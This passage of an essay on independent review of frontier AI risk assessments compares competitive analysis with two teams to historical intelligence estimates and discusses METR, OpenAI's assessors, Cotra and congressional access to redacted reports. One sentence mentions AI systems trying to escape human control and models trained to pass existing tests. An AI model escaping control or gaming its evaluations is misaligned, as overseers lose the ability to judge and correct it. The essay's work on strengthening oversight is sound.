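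Competitive analysis would give two teams the same internal data and ask them the same question. This might help because, in METR's own results, one choice about which models to include moved the answer from 1.9 to 1.4. Two teams that had to justify such choices to each other would show readers how much the answer depended on them. OpenAI now has four assessors, but each has its own agreed scope, so they may never answer the same question. The arrangement could become competitive analysis if OpenAI gave two of them the same question.

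Using several teams has practical drawbacks. Few people can do the work, and each additional team might leak secrets. A more serious problem is that the company picks the teams and could choose people who already agree with it, as the president's advisory board helped to do in 1976. Choosing one team likely to be alarmed and one likely to be reassured would reduce this problem, and having someone other than the company choose them would be better still. Team members should also believe what they argue, since psychologists' experiments suggest that sincere dissent provokes more thought than an assigned role does.

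In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra raises a more basic objection to relying on outside verdicts. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. An outsider's approval or dissent is therefore an opaque judgment. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it. The Army's 1960 footnote on Soviet missiles, which other people could check, supports this.

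Anthropic says some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. Secret estimates raised the same problem, and letting some officials read the whole text partly solved it. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see METR's full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. Members could then judge whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion. But they would also have to read the report, and few members read the estimate on Iraqi weapons.
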